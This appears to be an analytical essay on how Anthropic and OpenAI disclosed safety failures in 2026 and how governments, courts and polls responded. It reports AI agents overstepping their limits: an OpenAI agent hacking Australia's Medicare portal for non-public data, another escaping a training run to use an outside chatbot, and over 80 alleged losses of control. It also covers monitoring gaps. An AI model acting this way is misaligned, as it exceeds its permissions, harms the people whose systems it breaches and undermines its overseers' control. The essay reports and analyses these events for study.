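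Anthropic presents itself as an unusually careful developer, and that reputation could have either reduced or increased the damage. If goodwill works as insurance, as it may have done for BP's petrol prices, the reputation should have protected the company, but it also gave critics a claim to hold against it. Researchers could separate some of these influences by presenting the facts of Google's case to some people as a newspaper's discovery and to others as Google's own announcement, then asking how much they believe the company's next safety claim.

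### The promise to pause

Seven months before the Google story, Anthropic changed a public promise when nothing had gone wrong. According to its transparency pages, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which ties the training and release of more powerful models to safety measures. Under the policy, it would temporarily stop training such models if its safety procedures could not keep up.

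Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The old wording made a pause depend on whether the safeguards were adequate. The new wording also makes it depend on whether the company has a significant lead. Suppose, hypothetically, that in a given year there is a 20% chance that the safeguards fall short and a 25% chance that the company has a significant lead at the time. If the two are independent, the chance of a required pause is 20% under the old pledge and 5% under the new policy. The new condition is also harder for outsiders to check, because "significant" has no agreed meaning and the company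 knows more about its unreleased models than outsiders do.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer would achieve little if others carried on, because the careless companies would then set the pace. On 31 August it extended this reasoning to the whole industry, writing that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for developers to slow down together.

The charge against Anthropic is that the pledge earned it trust that it no longer deserves. Employees, customers and lawmakers could have treated the company as safer because it had promised to stop. The promise was easy to make in 2023, when the models were less capable and a forced pause looked distant. A careless company could have made it just as easily, so it was good evidence of caution only if breaking or withdrawing it later would seriously harm the company. By withdrawing it as competition grew, Anthropic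 gave people a reason to trust its other promises less the harder they might become to keep.

In the company's defence, competition had changed since 2023, and a promise that its managers no longer expected to keep would have misled anyone who relied on it. Withdrawing the promise openly let people adjust. Keeping it would have preserved the company's reputation only until it trained a model that the policy ruled out. Schweitzer and colleagues found lasting distrust after deception, but a company that announces a change of mind before acting on it has not deceived anyone about what it will do next.

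That defence is convincing for future decisions but weaker for those already made. People who had chosen to work for Anthropic, or had argued that voluntary promises made regulation unnecessary, could not undo those decisions. The defence also depends on when the managers concluded that the pledge was unworkable. If they announced the change soon afterwards, they were candid about a misjudgement, but if they had known for a year, they spent that year gaining trust from a promise they did not expect to keep, which is selective disclosure. A dated record of the internal discussion would show which happened, but outsiders have only the date of the new policy. Anthropic could also have protected itself by writing in 2023 that it would reconsider if its rivals did not make similar promises.

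Anthropic's conduct in the summer of 2026 is mixed evidence of whether it would stop work without the old pledge. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, and later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, so it was willing to stop some work. OpenAI was the first leading developer to reveal such a pause, and Anthropic was the second (Nolan, 2026). But most of the paused training had restarted by 31 August. Anthropic also risked falling less far behind because its main rival was pausing work too, so the episode is weak evidence of whether it would stop for long while others carried on.

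Version 3.0 relies more on publication than on promises. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is meant to "chart a course in public" for some of the company's most important safety goals. Anthropic also regularly reports on the risks its models pose. Because it can miss a goal without breaking a promise, outsiders have less to hold it to than they did under the pledge, though the risk reports may give them more to examine. In the report published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

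Anthropic made a more awkward admission in the same report. The filters it uses to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon were off for a large number of conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The pledge to pause without adequate safeguards was in force for about nine of those eleven months. Whether or not the gap broke the policy, people reassured by the pledge were assuming that the safeguards were on. They learned otherwise from this report, which was issued under the weaker policy, and The Next Web writes that most news coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating instead.

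## How governments and the public reacted to AI developers, September to November 2026

In September 2026 Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website three months earlier. The break-in did little damage, but OpenAI had known about it for at least four weeks before telling the government. The reaction in Australia is therefore better evidence of how delayed disclosure hurts a developer than the reaction to the Hugging Face attack, which did serious damage but was announced quickly by OpenAI.

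### The Medicare breach

An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened, partly from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

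| Australian date, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after a review of billions of earlier runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
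| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |
| By 24 September | Albanese tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government announces new rules for AI companies |

The public heard about the breach roughly 97 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI did not know about it, for at least 29 it knew but did not tell Australia, and for about the last 14 the Australian government had been told but the public had not. Much of the delay came from failing to detect the breach rather than failing to disclose it. But OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August, and two weeks later it published its long report on Hugging Face before it had told Australia.

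The email was fairly frank. OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to run commands on the server, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records. But the company described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff could easily take it for one more report of a software bug.

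OpenAI may have missed an easier opportunity to disclose the breach. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the government was formally told. Altman could have mentioned the breach then, unless he had gone three weeks without hearing about a break-in at a foreign government's website.

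The government was not entirely open either. Its messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

### OpenAI's apology

By 29 September, OpenAI had apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology in person at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, which Altman had declined to attend. "Our response here was not good enough," Kwon said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He added that the company had learnt it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

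Committee members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon answers that his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This presents the delay as a failure of competence, the kind of failure for which an apology worked best in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Kwon's answer plausibly explains whom OpenAI emailed, but it explains less well why the email took four weeks, since technical staff also want to know quickly that someone has broken into their server.

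Kwon offered stronger evidence from a later incident. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, and had therefore been able to alert the New South Wales state government to another hack within 48 hours. People in Schweitzer and colleagues' study regained trust after seeing repeated good conduct, and one prompt warning could be a start. But Australians also learned from it that OpenAI's agents had broken into another government system.

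The promise to share partial information is sensible, but a company that speaks early may have to withdraw part of its account, as Anthropic did that summer. OpenAI could avoid this by reporting early what its agents did and explaining why only after it has investigated.

### New rules for every developer

Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). He also said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. By November he was calling the hack minor, and HeadTopics reports that nobody expected the company to face penalties for it.

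His government instead decided to change the law for all AI companies. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. AI companies will have to report cyber incidents and cases where their systems misbehave, and a new regulator will be able to evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027 and is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent such harm.

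Companies that report in time should receive some protection from penalties, though the government has not yet decided how long they will have. This could affect whether a company confesses. Suppose, as before, that a company loses 1 point if it confesses and 2 if it is exposed, so it does better to confess only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. If legal protection cut the loss from confessing to 0.5 points and penalties raised the loss from exposure to 5, the company would do better to confess at any chance above 10%. These numbers are again invented, but they show how a law can make confessing worthwhile even when a company will probably not be caught.

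A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach, and it could discourage companies from looking. The regulator's own evaluations may help if they cover internal test runs as well as finished models. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. Such a law would also appeal to companies that already report because it would make their competitors report too.

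The Australian government released the review's recommendations but not the full report on the hack. Journalists at Albanese's press conference had to question him before they could study the details. There may be good security reasons to withhold the report, but doing so leaves Australians dependent on a summary from a government whose own agency took a day and a half to notice the warning.

### California's two complaints about OpenAI

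In the United States, state attorneys general led the official response. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena No. 26-0007* (2026), issued in August, demanded information about the Hugging Face attack and any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models that July. The second demand suggests that Alabama did not assume OpenAI had disclosed everything, though lawyers often draft subpoenas broadly.

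California went furthest, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. It makes two accusations that are easy to run together.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes one of the state's examples, from 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent allegedly escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and went on for another two hours until staff intervened.

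California's second claim is that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and sandboxes misled the public because the company failed to follow its own internal policies. Unsafe testing would be wrong, on the state's theory, even if OpenAI had promised nothing, and a false assurance would be misleading even if no agent had escaped.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state's public nuisance claim concerns unsafe development and testing. Its claim under the Unfair Competition Law covers both misleading statements and AI agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems. California could therefore win on unfair competition without proving that OpenAI misled anyone, and a settlement might leave unresolved whether it did.

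The state wants court-ordered changes, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would be at most $400,000, which would mean little to OpenAI. If it counted each of a million people who had read a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $5 billion. The records that OpenAI might have to produce in court could matter more to the public than either sum.

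### Eighty incidents, 27 of them public

California says OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state. The company had made 27 public by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had published at most about a third of them.

The figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks. An agent that briefly reached a website without permission might count as a loss of control, and some cases may still have been under investigation. Still, KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that 80 also exceeds the number independent researchers had found, so outsiders could not have worked out the full gap themselves.

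It's hard to say how serious the unpublished cases are. OpenAI might have published the most serious ones first and left only trivial ones. But its reporting rules set no deadline for complex cases involving third parties, so some of the worst could still be unpublished. The theory of unravelling predicts that a sceptical reader would assume they are.

OpenAI had warned in September that its first set of reports was not comprehensive, so readers knew that something was missing but not how much. In the vaccine experiments, vague admissions of uncertainty tended to harm trust more than numerical ones did. If OpenAI had published a running total of known incidents, with a sentence on how it counts them, readers would have learned the number from the company before a prosecutor gave it.

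California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the allegation is right, OpenAI disclosed information selectively to a regulator. However, anything it handed over could have become evidence against it, so its reluctance is weaker evidence of terrible secrets than it would be if the company had no lawsuit to fear.

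OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misbehaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He said it had notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the state. He also objected that California was singling out OpenAI for an industry-wide problem. That answers the charge of unsafe testing better than the charge of misleading the public. If every laboratory struggles to contain its agents, OpenAI's accidents are easier to excuse, but the company had less basis for its assurances about oversight.

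The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that on 22 November, six days after filing the suit, California Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". The case had not moved beyond the complaint, and no court had tested the allegations.

### What the polls asked

Several American polls that year asked about AI or the companies developing it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports one by Quinnipiac University. Tangermann's *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (2026) describes a survey that the Pew Research Center conducted in June and published in August.

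| Poll and interview dates | US adults | Result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | 52% are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life | 37% in 2021 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 | 39% think AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% in August |
| Reuters/Ipsos, same poll | 1,277 | 73% worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm | |
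| Quinnipiac, 24 to 27 September | 1,202 | 74% do not trust the leaders of AI companies | |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | 1,202 | 53% think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | 1,202 | 72% would oppose a new data centre in their community | 65% in March |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

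Americans were clearly uneasy, but the polls reveal little about how much the incidents contributed. Pew interviewed people before the attack on Hugging Face, so the 15-point rise in unease it found since 2021 must have other causes. Many people feared for their jobs, for instance, and 71% of Pew's respondents expected AI to reduce employment over the next two decades.

An earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll was taken in August, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already announced break-ins by then. The three-point rise since then could also be due to chance. If the August sample was of similar size, each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the margin for the difference between them is about four points.

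Quinnipiac's finding on trust comes closest to measuring credibility, but there is no earlier reading to compare it with, so Americans may have distrusted the leaders of AI companies just as much in the spring. The poll's seven-point rise in opposition to data centres is more likely to be a real change, but Claims Journal attributes the backlash against data centres to electricity prices.

### Why the polls can't show the effect of withholding

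The incidents, the delayed disclosures and the warnings reached the public almost together. In the first three weeks of September, new incidents came to light at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A researcher at Anthropic resigned over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and a colleague who remained there estimated the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%. Leading developers called for a slowdown. The news about Medicare broke as Quinnipiac's interviews began. A respondent who distrusted AI companies at the end of the month could have been reacting to any of these events, or to noise from a nearby data centre.

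Some of the worry may come from people who believed the companies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Someone who believed those calls would naturally worry that the companies had not yet done enough, just as people who turned against the Johnson & Johnson vaccine had often believed the agencies' warning. The 73% who worried probably include both people who believed the developers and people who didn't.

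The questions also treat the industry as a single body. YouGov's 13 November question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), asked about the "leaders of major AI companies" together, so someone who trusted one company and thought another dishonest would have had to average the two. By November there was another reason to distrust OpenAI in particular. Eight state attorneys general had sued the company on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

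A survey experiment could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could describe the Medicare breach to all respondents, tell half that OpenAI reported it on the day it found out and the other half that it waited four weeks, and then ask everyone how much they believed the company's next statement about safety. If distrust started near the level Quinnipiac found, the researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Each group would be nearly as large as Quinnipiac's whole sample, which may be one reason newspapers' polls seldom include such comparisons.

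Usage figures would not show whether people trusted OpenAI either. ChatGPT could gain users rapidly while distrust of OpenAI was widespread, just as BP's customers may have bought petrol from a company they didn't believe. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a letter can judge the result herself, but she can't check what an agent did during a training run. Her employer may also require her to use ChatGPT.

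Investment is also weak evidence that people believe what AI companies say about safety. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an August report that AI-related companies in California had attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors may expect a company to make a lot of money without believing everything it says about safety.

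### Did OpenAI's failures hurt its competitors?

Governments' attention extended beyond OpenAI. Australia's planned law would cover every AI company, although the Medicare breach that prompted it involved only one. In September, Bonta said his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

This looks like spillover, but it isn't clear that OpenAI's conduct caused it. Anthropic, Google and Meta had also had break-ins, so a regulator could investigate any of them for those alone. A general law may also be only a sensible precaution, just as governments require all airlines, including those they trust, to report near misses.

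Executives from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also attended the Sydney hearings, but the inquiry covered AI broadly, including copyright, and might have called them anyway. Anthropic used the hearings to distinguish itself from OpenAI. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites. "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked," he told the committee.

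Orr's statement is a better kind of reassurance because it describes a search and acknowledges that the search may have missed something. That caveat matters because Anthropic's first search, in July, missed a case. The statement also makes a specific claim that Australia can check if its new regulator gets access to the transcripts.

OpenAI had the opposite incentive. It encouraged people to judge the industry as a whole by describing the problem as one that every major laboratory had identified. This description is partly true and may spare OpenAI some blame, but it also spreads suspicion to competitors with better disclosures or milder incidents. California has so far sued only OpenAI, which suggests that at least one regulator distinguishes it from its competitors, whether because of the damage, the assurances or the alleged obstruction.

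Australia was probably the best place to measure spillover among the public, because the news there in late September was mainly about one company. In August, a JWS Research survey had found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The public did not yet know about Medicare, so repeating the question in October would have shown whether opinion of AI had worsened. Asking about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separately in both surveys would also have shown whether Australians blamed only the company that had kept quiet or all three.
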